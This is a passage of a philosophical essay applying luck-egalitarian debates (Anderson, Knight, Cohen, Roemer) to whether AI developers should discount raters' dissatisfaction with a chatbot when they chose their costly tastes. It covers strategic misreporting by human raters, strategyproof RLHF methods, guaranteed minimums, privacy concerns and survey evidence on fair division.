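Squared harms seem more realistic, because losing a little priority is a nuisance, while losing nearly all of it could leave someone with a system they can't use. Scaling is confusing, though, because an r of 0.32 could mean either that C is certainly responsible for about a third of the shortfall or that there is a 32% chance C is responsible for all of it. A 32% discount is correct in the first case but certain to be wrong in the second.

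### What would people say if they knew the rule?

Asking people how they acquired a taste looked fairly promising earlier. In the made-up figures, 77% of the people who said they had cultivated the taste really had, just above the threshold of 75%. But those figures left out any reason to lie, and someone in C's position would lose 0.23 by admitting to ear training.

Suppose people hear about the discount. Of 1,000 people with the taste, 300 cultivated it, and the share of them who admit it falls from 80% to 20%. Mistaken admissions by the other 700 fall from 10% to 1%. Now 67 people say they cultivated the taste, and 60 of them, or about 90%, are right. The admissions look more reliable than before, but developers now discount only a fifth of the people they meant to discount, namely those who were honest or hadn't heard about the rule. If everybody learns to deny cultivating the taste,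 the answers are uninformative, and the probability that any one person cultivated it goes back to 30%.

People could also claim a circumstance they don't have. C could invent a strict verse teacher at age six, which would be very hard to check. Language is easier to check, but a fluent bilingual could write to the system in the badly supported language, and Roemer's method would then attribute part of the low score to the language. If developers also corrected for low expectations, as they might for Rosa, even A could gain by claiming to have learned to expect little. Under any of these rules, a lower r never reduces anyone's weight, so everyone has a reason to seem less responsible.

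Requiring proof would help with some of this, but it would hurt honest people who have no records. Mia probably can't document that her family read verse aloud every evening.

Punishment wouldn't work very well either. Suppose developers ignore proven liars completely, so that their scores fall to 0. C can tell the truth and get 0.18, or lie and get 0.41 unless the developers find out. Lying gives C a higher score on average unless they catch more than about 57% of liars. A test that accurate would probably also flag some honest people, and the punishment would be worse for them than the original discount.

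These figures come from a system with three stakeholders. In a system with a million, one person's lie would hardly change the policy. But people who share a taste could agree to make the same false claim, and advice about what to say could spread quickly.

### Exaggerated ratings

Someone can also lie about how dissatisfied they are. If C is at 0.75 but appears to be at 0.25, developers need to find the true score. Once they have it, C counts the same as A, and the developers don't need a theory of responsibility. If C's taste is instead cultivated, the 0.25 is accurate, and the only question is how much others should give up because of it.

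If developers mistake exaggeration for a cultivated taste, they keep a false record of what C wants and argue about whether C chose those wants. If they make the opposite mistake, they wrongly conclude that C is content.

People can exaggerate their preferences through comparisons alone. C has a two-point preference for metrical answers, as Mia does, and would normally choose them 88% of the time. By choosing them 98% of the time, C makes the preference look like four points.

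*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan et al., 2025) shows that people can benefit from lying under a max-min objective. A method is strategyproof if nobody can get a better outcome by misreporting their preferences. In the paper's example, a system chooses between two answers for two people. The first person cares about one feature of the answers and is indifferent to another, but pretends to dislike the second feature.

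| | First person's true score | Second person's true score | First person's score as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Answer b | 3/4 | 3/8 | 3/4 |

If both are honest, the lowest score is 1/2 under answer a and 3/8 under answer b, so the system chooses a. After the lie, the lowest score under a appears to be 0, so the system chooses b. The liar gains 1/4 and the honest person loses 1/8.

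Less extreme objectives have the same weakness. *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (2026), which studies votes on how to split a budget between projects, notes that neither the egalitarian rule nor the Nash rule is strategyproof. In one example, a voter raises their own utility under the egalitarian rule from 1/2 to 2/3 by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single liar can also make a method that maximises average welfare choose an almost worthless policy, by claiming to care intensely about a feature that nobody values.

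*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) similarly finds that, without payments, groups that submit whole reward models can usually gain by misreporting. These results show that people could gain by lying, but not how many actually do. But *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats the people who rate outputs as strategic "once they understand the aggregation rule", and developers could hardly keep a responsibility discount secret from the people it affects.

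### Can developers make honest ratings pay?

Exact strategyproofness can greatly reduce average welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k people, any strategyproof method can, in the worst case, achieve only 1/k of the average welfare of the best policy. With 100 people, that could mean getting 1% of what was possible. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. With three or more possible outcomes, a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one particular voter or only ever choose between two fixed options. Both kinds of rule can fail to choose an outcome that nearly everyone likes.

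They therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof, called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of values that makes the observed answers most probable.) The method assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as metre or length, and that people choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. It estimates each person's weights, with a margin of error, from their own comparisons. It then takes the median weight across people for each feature, which gives a range of possible medians because each person's weight could lie anywhere within its margin. It chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward across these medians.

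The median protects against exaggeration. Suppose five people's weights on metre are −2, −1, −1, 1 and 2. The average is −0.2 and the median is −1. If the last person claims a weight of 20 instead of 2, the average rises to 3.4, but the median stays at −1.

For this to work, the policy must be able to change each feature independently of the others. A developer would need a way to make answers more metrical without making them longer or less clear, which seems unlikely for prose. Each person's comparisons must also cover the full range of policies that a lie could produce, or the guarantee gets weaker.

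If these conditions hold, the most that anyone can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per person. Four times as many comparisons would halve this limit. The loss in average welfare is at most of the order of

√(d/k) + k√(d/n).

The first term comes from using a median instead of an average and falls as the number of people, k, grows. The second comes from errors in estimating people's weights and rises with k. To keep the second term constant with ten times as many people, developers would need a hundred times as many comparisons from each person.

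The first term also seems to require fairly symmetrically distributed tastes. If 90 people have a weight of −0.1 on metre and 10 have a weight of 2, the average is 0.11 but the median is −0.1. Adding more people in the same proportions would not close the gap. This is a serious problem for an egalitarian, because a small group with strong preferences is often the group that a max-min objective is meant to protect. The method aims at average welfare in any case, so developers who adopted it would give up the priority for badly served people that made the filter necessary. Kleine Buening and colleagues support the method with proofs but report no experiments.

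Wojtowicz and colleagues remove the incentive to exaggerate more simply, by using only which of two outputs each person prefers. One of their rules picks a person at random for each question and chooses as that person would. Nobody gains by overstating a preference, because the rule ignores its strength. But ignoring strength also means the rule can lose an unlimited amount of welfare in the worst case, where a few people care intensely and most others lean slightly the other way. The loss was limited in the four sets of real preferences the researchers tested, on subjects such as kidney allocation and chatbot answers.

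Another approach limits what lying can achieve. Under the rule in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), a group that makes up a share w of the population can't push the probability of its favourite output above (1 + w)/2 by misreporting. This limit is loose, since a group with 10% of the population could still push that probability up to 55%.

### Honest ratings don't reveal where a taste came from

Even if one of these methods worked perfectly, developers would learn only what people want now. Tom trained himself to have the taste Mia grew up with, so they now prefer the same policies.

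Better mathematics can't extend the methods to questions about the past as long as developers have only people's word for the answers. If saying "I never chose this" leads to a policy that Mia likes better, Tom will like it better too, and he can say the same words. A strategyproof rule would therefore have to make both answers equally good for them, and then it wouldn't be a responsibility filter.

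Under the random rule from Wojtowicz and colleagues, honesty remains the best strategy when developers give some people a higher chance of selection, but only if those chances don't depend on what people report. A discount based on people's own accounts of their past breaks that condition.

Payments could change Tom's incentives. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* mentions older schemes that pay people for truthful answers that nobody can check directly. Developers could try one on questions about how tastes began, but the payment would have to be worth more to Tom than the priority he would lose by answering truthfully.

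### Would anyone form cheaper tastes?

Supporters of a filter might hope that it would discourage people from acquiring costly tastes. The trading example suggests that this incentive could be large. Suppose a third of a large population has cultivated a taste for metrical prose, with the same scores and possible trades as before. At p = −1, people with ordinary tastes end up 0.18 ahead of the others without a filter and 0.64 ahead with a full correction, and someone who took up the taste would lose that much.

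For rare tastes, the filter makes hardly any difference. If only one person in 1,000 has the taste, that person ends up at about 0.03 without a filter and at 0 with one. Others would lose so much by accommodating that person that even nine times the weight doesn't help.

But few people seem likely to respond. Tom took up ear training to become a more demanding reader, and the effect on a chatbot's training objective would have been a strange reason to stop. Many people formed their tastes before these systems existed. Poorer players in the investment game quickly learned to contribute more, but they were playing for money and could see what each choice earned them. A taste for metrical prose takes years to form, and by then the developers may have changed the objective several times. Even people who know about the filter would find it easier to acquire the taste anyway and deny having chosen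 it.

Organisations might respond more. A publisher treated as a single stakeholder could decide against a very strict house style if it knew that adopting one would lead the system to give its complaints less weight. It is less clear whether we should want that, since some demanding standards are useful to other people.

People who never chose their costly taste can also be worse off when fewer others share it. If the filter leads people like Tom not to train their ears, developers will have less data about the taste he would have shared with Mia, and the system may serve her even worse.

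## Is the discount fair to the people it falls on?

If developers set every responsibility score correctly and nobody lies to them, some people will still get worse service because of the discount. Critics of luck egalitarianism think this can be unjust even when those people brought their situation on themselves.

### The driver at the roadside

Anderson (1999), in *What Is the Point of Equality?*, imagines an uninsured driver who makes an illegal turn and causes a crash. The ambulance crew learn that he was at fault and leave him to die. She is mainly criticizing the philosopher Eric Rakowski, who thinks people should bear the results of almost any risk they knowingly took. She argues that on his view the crew have done nothing unjust, and that if the driver survives but loses his sight, the post office has to admit the guide dogs of people born blind but may turn his away.

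A responsibility filter could make the same distinction. Suppose two blind people rely on a chatbot to describe images, and each scores it 0.25 because the descriptions are poor. One was born blind and the other is the driver. If r reflects how people came to be dissatisfied, only the person born blind keeps full priority, a result hardly anyone would defend.

Knight (2005), in *In Defence of Luck Egalitarianism*, replies that the philosophers Anderson criticises wouldn't abandon the driver either. Dworkin supports tax-funded healthcare, for example, and Rakowski was only working out what his principle implies when nothing else overrides it. Knight would let urgent need override responsibility. The hospital would treat the driver and send him a bill if he could afford it, and careful patients might come first if there wasn't enough treatment for everyone.

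Anderson (1999) took a similar position when she answered her critics. In Arneson's mountain rescue case, she would save the schoolchildren first and put people who kept the rules ahead of people who broke them. But if there are enough rescuers, they must save the drunk tourists too and fine them afterwards.

Knight's safety net saves the driver, but it isn't part of luck egalitarianism. Knight (2011), in *Responsibility, Desert, and Justice*, later argued that under the familiar version of the view, people who can't meet their basic needs because of their own negligence get no help. He thought a theory based on desert would do better, since being responsible for a disaster wouldn't be enough to rule out help. White (2016), in *Justice and Solidarity*, worries that luck egalitarians who add a safety net are combining two different ideas of equality, one in which people bear the consequences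 of their own choices and another in which they face those consequences together. That is a fair complaint about the theory, but developers can use both principles if they decide in advance which takes priority.

### A minimum that no discount may breach

The simplest way to add a safety net to an objective is a constraint:

maximise W(ũ₁, …, ũₙ), subject to uᵢ ≥ m for every stakeholder i.

The discount changes the corrected scores ũ inside W, but the minimum m applies to people's actual scores. In the earlier trading example, a full correction at p = −1 leaves C at 0.18 and A and B at 0.82 each. A minimum of 0.25 would raise C to 0.25 and lower A and B by 0.07 each, to 0.75. With a minimum of 0.41, C would do as well as with no filter.

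Guaranteeing one person a level of satisfaction can require very large sacrifices from others, though. If only one person in 1,000 loves metrical prose and the same trades are available, raising that person's satisfaction from 0 to 0.25 lowers everyone else's by 0.25. Arneson made this objection to Anderson's own theory, which guarantees everyone certain basic freedoms. Some people can't reach the guaranteed level however many resources they receive, and others would need too many. Anderson accepted that the guarantee would need exceptions, provided we could justify them to the people they leave worst off.

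The problem is less serious if developers guarantee particular things instead of satisfaction. Anderson wanted to guarantee what people need to escape oppression and take part in society as equals, such as being able to move around and appear in public without shame. For a chatbot, the equivalent might be accurate answers in a language and format the person can use. Developers could test whether people can fill in a benefits form or take a medicine correctly with the system's help. C can do both with plain prose, so the guarantee wouldn't require metre. Both blind people would get usable descriptions. Rosa, who no longer minds clumsy answers, would benefit too, because the test would catch errors that her ratings miss.

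A guaranteed minimum isn't enough to ensure fairness, however. Knight and Arneson both object that Anderson's theory does too little to address inequalities above that level. (She does worry about great wealth when it buys political influence.) If speakers of one language get adequate answers and speakers of another get excellent ones, everyone has the minimum, but a luck egalitarian would still see an unchosen disadvantage.

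How much the minimum matters depends on what the system is for. Someone who gets poor film recommendations can look elsewhere. If the system is the only practical way to reach a tax office, a low score could mean hardship.

### People who choose a costly duty

Anderson's other main example is people who look after children or sick relatives. Almost all of them are women, and the work often leaves them poor or dependent on a partner's wage, which exposes them to exploitation and violence. Rakowski would treat this as a way of life they have chosen. Arneson and Cohen don't help them much either, according to Roemer. Anderson quotes him as saying that, on Arneson and Cohen's view, society owes people no compensation "on account of their moral views". She calls the result "egalitarianism for egoists alone".

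Knight accepts that luck egalitarians hadn't fully dealt with feminist criticism of markets. But he thinks their own principles can justify paying carers. Dworkin held that people should pay the price of their lives, measured by what others give up for them. If carers stopped working, society would have to provide the care itself, so their choice saves other people money. Paying carers above the unregulated market rate is then a way of recognising what they contribute.

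Something similar could happen with a chatbot. Ines moves back to her village to look after her father, who can read only the local language. She starts using the system in that language, knowing the answers will be worse, and her score falls to 0.25. A filter based only on choice and foresight would give her an r of 1. On Knight's account, developers should also consider how her choice helps others, which would give them good reason not to discount her claim.

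### Costly convictions

Knight's reply works for carers because other people benefit from what they do. It is less useful for a religious commitment that matters mainly to the believer. Suppose Hana and Leo belong to a faith that requires sacred names to appear in a particular form, and both are upset when a chatbot gets this wrong. Hana grew up in the faith, while Leo converted at forty after long reflection.

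Dworkin would compensate neither of them, since they both identify with their beliefs. Cohen's 1989 view favours Hana but not Leo, although they now hold the same beliefs and are bothered by the same errors. His later view, which protects tastes that rest on judgments of value, would support both. So would Scanlon's, on the natural assumption that religion is an important interest. Anderson objects that Arneson's original principle would sometimes make the state subsidise extremely costly religious ceremonies that people feel bound to perform. She thinks proposals like this make egalitarians look willing to coerce some people to serve the private ends of others.

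In Knight's example, a teacher takes a badly paid job in a developing country when a comfortable one was available at home. The choice is irresponsible if we judge it only by the teacher's own interests, but it doesn't make the teacher less deserving. A filter should therefore not treat every choice that leaves someone worse off as a reason for a discount. But to separate admirable convictions from mere extravagance, developers would have to judge which convictions are good, and they are in no position to tell Leo whether his conversion was a mistake.

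They could avoid this by never discounting a conviction, but that would give people a strong reason to describe their tastes as convictions, and C might do so sincerely.

Many conflicts over convictions don't depend on whether people are responsible for their convictions. If the system can recognise Hana, it can write sacred names correctly for her with almost no effect on A and B. If she wants it to use the same forms with everyone, or to refuse to discuss her religion critically with anyone, A and B would lose something. The best reason to deny her request is that their conversations are their own business. This reason would be just as good if she couldn't help her beliefs, so developers need a rule based on whose conversation it is rather than on a responsibility score.

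### When the person who is hard to please is right

AI training raises a further problem, because people's ratings are evidence about the outputs as well as claims to better service. Nadia, a pharmacist, is dissatisfied with a chatbot because it sometimes gives the wrong dose of a medicine. A and B like the same answers because they can't see the mistakes. Nadia chose to study for years, and could have foreseen that she would become harder to satisfy. If r depends only on choice and foreseeability, she is as responsible for her dissatisfaction as someone who cultivated a taste for metrical prose.

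Some filters would discard what she knows. Developers lose her comparisons if they exclude her, and if they substitute her former taste, they rely on the judgment of someone who couldn't yet tell a right dose from a wrong one. A lower weight or a fixed correction keeps her ratings intact but reduces their influence.

Suppose Nadia scores the current answers 0.25 and would have scored them 0.65 if she had never studied, so a full correction adds 0.40. Developers could fix the doses, which would raise Nadia's score by 0.05, but the answers would become longer, so A and B would each rate them 0.05 lower. Suppose also that A and B would rate the current answers 0.10 lower if they knew about the errors.

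| | Nadia's score | Nadia's corrected score | A's and B's own ratings | A's and B's informed ratings | W with own ratings | W with informed ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current answers | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Answers with correct doses | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

At p = −1, the filtered objective corrects the wrong doses only if it uses A and B's informed ratings instead of the ratings they actually give. The discount on Nadia's own claim is the same with either set of ratings, so the objective can discount her claim and still use her knowledge to revise its estimate of what is good for A and B.

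Developers would need to ask Nadia two questions. Her answer to "Is this dose correct?" provides evidence about the dose, while her answer to "Which answer do you prefer?" also reflects her preference for brevity or technical language. An ordinary comparison mixes the two. Developers could also hire pharmacists to check answers without counting the pharmacists as stakeholders, which would keep the roles separate from the start. The 0.10 would still be a guess unless developers explained the errors to some users and asked them to rate the answers again.

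This is harder when the answer can't be looked up in a reference book. A trained editor may notice that a paragraph is confusing before other readers can say why, and developers can check this by testing how well people understand it. But if C says that metrical prose is simply better, there may be nothing to test. C could be noticing a quality that A would come to value, or could just have learned to want something that A never will. Developers might give A metrical answers for a while to find out, but this would change the tastes they were trying to measure.

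### Having to prove that it isn't your fault

Jonathan Wolff objected in 1998 that luck egalitarian policies humiliate the people they are meant to help. As *What's So Shameful About Shameful Revelations?* explains his argument, people without marketable talents would have to tell the state that they lack them, and revealing something they consider shameful would undermine their self-respect. Anderson adds that uncertainty can protect people's pride. Low-paid workers can say they preferred to put their effort into something other than paid work, but to receive compensation, they would have to show that they couldn't have done better.

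*What's So Shameful About Shameful Revelations?* answers that shame depends on what people believe gives a person value. In an ideal egalitarian society, nobody would judge people's worth by their marketable talents, so nobody would be ashamed to lack them. This may be right, but it won't comfort anyone who has to admit now that they lack such talents.

Knight compares the inquiry to an insurance company's requirement that claimants tell the truth. Honest claimants have nothing to be ashamed of, since the same misfortune could have happened to anyone. But an insurer normally asks about one event after someone makes a claim. A system that inspects users' histories might search the conversations of everyone with a low score, most of whom would never have asked for anything. The search might cover years of conversations, including ones about illness, debts and family quarrels.

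Not every finding would be humiliating. Tom is proud of his ear training, and Mia has no reason to be ashamed that her family read verse aloud. But someone might dislike ordinary answers because they have trouble reading. To keep full priority, that person would have to show that they can't read better, rather than that they never bothered to learn. This is very close to Wolff's original case.

Developers could spare people the confession by inspecting their histories quietly and telling nobody the result. But Anderson thinks disrespect can be wrong even if it does no harm. She thinks racial segregation in American schools, for example, would have been wrong even if black pupils had suffered no psychological damage, because it branded them as inferior. On this view, secrecy can't excuse a score that expresses contempt. Still, recording that someone chose a taste needn't express contempt,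 and the loss of privacy seems the stronger objection.

Arneson holds that large enough gains in well-being can outweigh insult and stigma. He also says that when information about responsibility is unavailable or burdensome to obtain, we should adopt whatever policies do best without it. In the trading example, a full discount gives A and B 0.23 each and takes 0.23 from C. That is a modest benefit for reading everyone's private conversations, so the inspection could be unjustified even under Arneson's theory.

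Developers could avoid most of it by setting r to 0 unless they had strong evidence for a higher number, so nobody would have to prove their innocence. Anderson would often go further and ignore the past. She supports the American practice of allocating donor organs by how many years of life they are likely to add, because she doesn't want dying patients to compete over who lived more virtuously. Developers could similarly ask what would help C now and how much that would burden others.

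### What if nobody is responsible?

Some philosophers doubt that anyone is responsible in the way luck egalitarianism seems to require. If our genes and surroundings ultimately determine our choices, it may be unfair to make anyone worse off for choosing badly. If so, a filter should not discount any dissatisfaction.

Knight (2006), in *The Metaphysical Case for Luck Egalitarianism*, replies much as Cohen did to Dworkin's regress argument: if nobody is responsible for anything, luck egalitarianism compensates everyone, just as an egalitarianism that ignores responsibility would. But if people are sometimes responsible, only luck egalitarianism can take that into account. Knight therefore thinks uncertainty about free will favours luck egalitarianism.

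He uses a society of three people to illustrate how to act under this uncertainty. Two have 15 units of advantage each, and the third has 69. One of the poorer two made choices that the rich person declined, while the other acted just as the rich person did.

| View of free will | The poorer person who chose differently | The poorer person who was unlucky | The rich person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is responsible | 33 | 33 | 33 |
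| People are responsible for their choices | 15 | 42 | 42 |
| Second view twice as likely as the first | 21 | 39 | 39 |
| First view twice as likely as the second | 27 | 36 | 36 |

The last two rows are averages of the first two, weighted by how likely each view is to be true. We can do the same for C's taste. If nobody is responsible, C should get the unfiltered 0.41, and if C is fully responsible, the full correction gives 0.18. If full responsibility is twice as likely as no responsibility, the average is 0.26, slightly above C's original score. If it is half as likely, the average is 0.34. A developer who takes these doubts seriously would therefore never apply a full discount. A mistake about free will would also affect everyone with a discount, whereas a mistake about Mia's childhood affects only Mia.

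Fleurbaey, whom Knight quotes, suggests that even if compatibilists like Roemer are right about responsibility, responsibility may justify praise and blame but not differences in welfare. Someone whose behaviour we can fully explain by its causes has good grounds to complain about a penalty. Knight suspects that we usually want to act on blame, especially when people exploit a generous system. But if Fleurbaey is right, Knight says, luck egalitarians should simply hold people responsible for less.

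Samuel Scheffler, another critic, points out that choosing wisely is a skill that some people have more of than others. Knight would treat a lack of this skill as itself a disadvantage, which calls for compensation unless the person is responsible for it. So if C took up metrical prose because C has always been bad at judging consequences, r should be lower. This is sensible in theory, but developers would have to find out one more private fact.

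### What people accept in experiments

The philosophical disagreements don't settle what people in general would consider fair. Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, asked respondents to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados between two men, Jones and Smith. In one version, the men wanted the fruit only for a vitamin. Jones's body could extract 100 milligrams from each grapefruit and none from avocados, while Smith's could extract 50 from each grapefruit or avocado. Another version kept the numbers but replaced the vitamin with taste. Jones would pay up to a dollar a pound for grapefruit and hated avocados, while Smith would pay up to 50 cents a pound for either. Yaari and Bar-Hillel also varied how much Smith got from the fruit. Each respondent saw one problem and usually chose from five divisions.

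| What differed, and Smith's number (Jones's was 100) | Respondents | Chose equal benefit | Chose the highest total benefit | Split each fruit equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs, 50 | 163 | 82% | 2% | 8% |
| Tastes, 50 | 122 | 28% | 35% | 9% |
| Needs, 20 | 146 | 82% | 3% | 4% |
| Tastes, 20 | 102 | 6% | 47% | 12% |
| Needs, 9.1 | 52 | 38% | 12% | 17% |

Most people still gave Smith enough fruit to equalise the benefit when his body became worse at using the vitamin, but hardly anyone did when he merely valued the fruit less. An objective that uses only scores would have to treat both versions alike, so these answers support the idea that the source of a low score can matter.

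The responses also suggest a limit on the priority for people with greater needs. In the last version, most respondents rejected the equal-benefit division, which would leave Jones with only 2 grapefruit. That division would still be optimal under a max-min objective.

The study's support for a responsibility filter is less clear. Respondents favoured needs over tastes without being told whether Smith had chosen his tastes. This fits Scanlon's view, that an interest's importance matters more than its history, at least as well as it fits Cohen's. The measure of taste is also a problem, because someone who will pay only 20 cents for a grapefruit may not care much about grapefruit, while C cares a great deal about prose. Giving Jones more fruit could just mean giving it to the person who wants it most.

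People were more evenly divided over a third kind of difference, in beliefs. When Jones and Smith disagreed about how much vitamin the fruits contained, 34% of 145 respondents ignored their opinions and split each fruit equally, while 51% equalised the amount each man believed he was getting. In another problem, two brothers disagreed about the value of an inheritance, and 52% of 62 respondents ignored their beliefs. Developers would face a similar question if C were dissatisfied with correct answers because C thought they were wrong.

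Most respondents were applicants to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem between 1978 and 1980. These applicants were mostly aged 18 to 23 and had five minutes to answer at the end of an entrance examination. Economists and economics students in Israel and the United States gave almost the same answers to the first problem about needs, which is some reassurance. But Yaari and Bar-Hillel had no evidence that people would divide real goods the same way.

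### Why effort and risk are different

Some findings about effort give more support to holding people responsible. Schokkaert and Overlaet (1989), in *Moral Intuitions and Economic Models of Distributive Justice*, adapted the questionnaire method to people who produce something together. Their results suggested that people see differences in effort as the main justification for unequal treatment. In the investment game from *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, players likewise earned more by contributing a larger share of what they started with.

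In both settings, effort helps produce what people then divide. C also made an effort, but it gave C a more demanding ear and produced nothing for A and B to share. Someone could consistently think that hard workers should earn more and that C should get no less help than anyone else. Nadia's case is closer to the production setting, because her studies improve the answers other people receive.

White sets out the usual argument for making gamblers bear their losses, which is that they accepted the risk of a loss in exchange for a possible gain and could have declined the bet. C did gain the pleasure of good metre from the ear training. But twenty years ago C couldn't have known the odds of a bad chatbot, so the comparison with a deliberate bet is weak.

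A more direct test would vary both whether Smith has a need or a taste and how he came to have it. One group of respondents could read that Smith had always disliked cheap food, and another that he had trained himself to dislike it. Two more groups could read that he had a medical need, either from birth or because of his own carelessness. If people discounted the trained taste more than the lifelong one, choice would matter to them. If they discounted both tastes equally, the discount would depend mostly on whether Smith had a need or a taste.

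### Who should draw the line?

Roemer leaves each society to decide what counts as a circumstance. In a passage Knight quotes, Roemer calls his proposal "political and not metaphysical". Knight thinks most people know too little about free will to decide well, and that rhetoric and self-interest would distort public debate. He would prefer a committee of leading specialists who represent the main positions and estimate how likely each is to be true. Fleurbaey had also worried about Roemer's approach, calling it a "dangerous tool for wanton applications of biased ideologies".

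The committee could help estimate the chance that people are ever responsible, but it is much less clear that specialists in free will could say who should bear the burden of C's taste. White distinguishes being responsible for an action from having to bear its consequences. If a friend borrows your car and someone crashes into it, the accident may not be her fault, but you might still expect her to arrange the repair. White doubts that we can work out which outcomes people must answer for without already having a theory of what they owe each other. If he is right, experts can't discover the line between choice and circumstance first, because drawing it is partly a decision about justice.

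Developers have the data, but they also have an interest in calling C's dissatisfaction chosen, because that gives them less reason to improve the system. Their own choice of training data may have caused part of the dissatisfaction.

Stakeholders know what the discount would mean for them, but deciding it by a simple vote would be unfair. A and B each gain 0.23 if the discount applies fully to C, and they outnumber C two to one. People with common tastes could vote to call rare tastes a choice, so the people who most need protection would usually lose. It might help to ask a random sample of people who don't yet know how well the system would serve them, though most people already know whether their language or tastes are unusual.

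A public body would have less to gain from either answer. It could decide which circumstances never count against anyone, set the guaranteed minimum and hear complaints, while developers measured how well the system served each group. But developers of a system shared by many countries would still need to reconcile different rules. If one country treats religion as a circumstance and another treats it as a choice, Leo's r could be 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Developers can follow both rules when they personalise answers, but a single shared policy needs one set of weights.

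Which body should set the rule may also depend on the system. Anderson's limits on judging responsibility apply to what the state owes its citizens, and she allows private groups to make finer judgments about the goods they control. A film recommendation company could therefore choose its own rule and let dissatisfied customers leave. People who need a chatbot to claim public benefits can't easily leave, so they have a much stronger claim to a rule that has been publicly justified to them.
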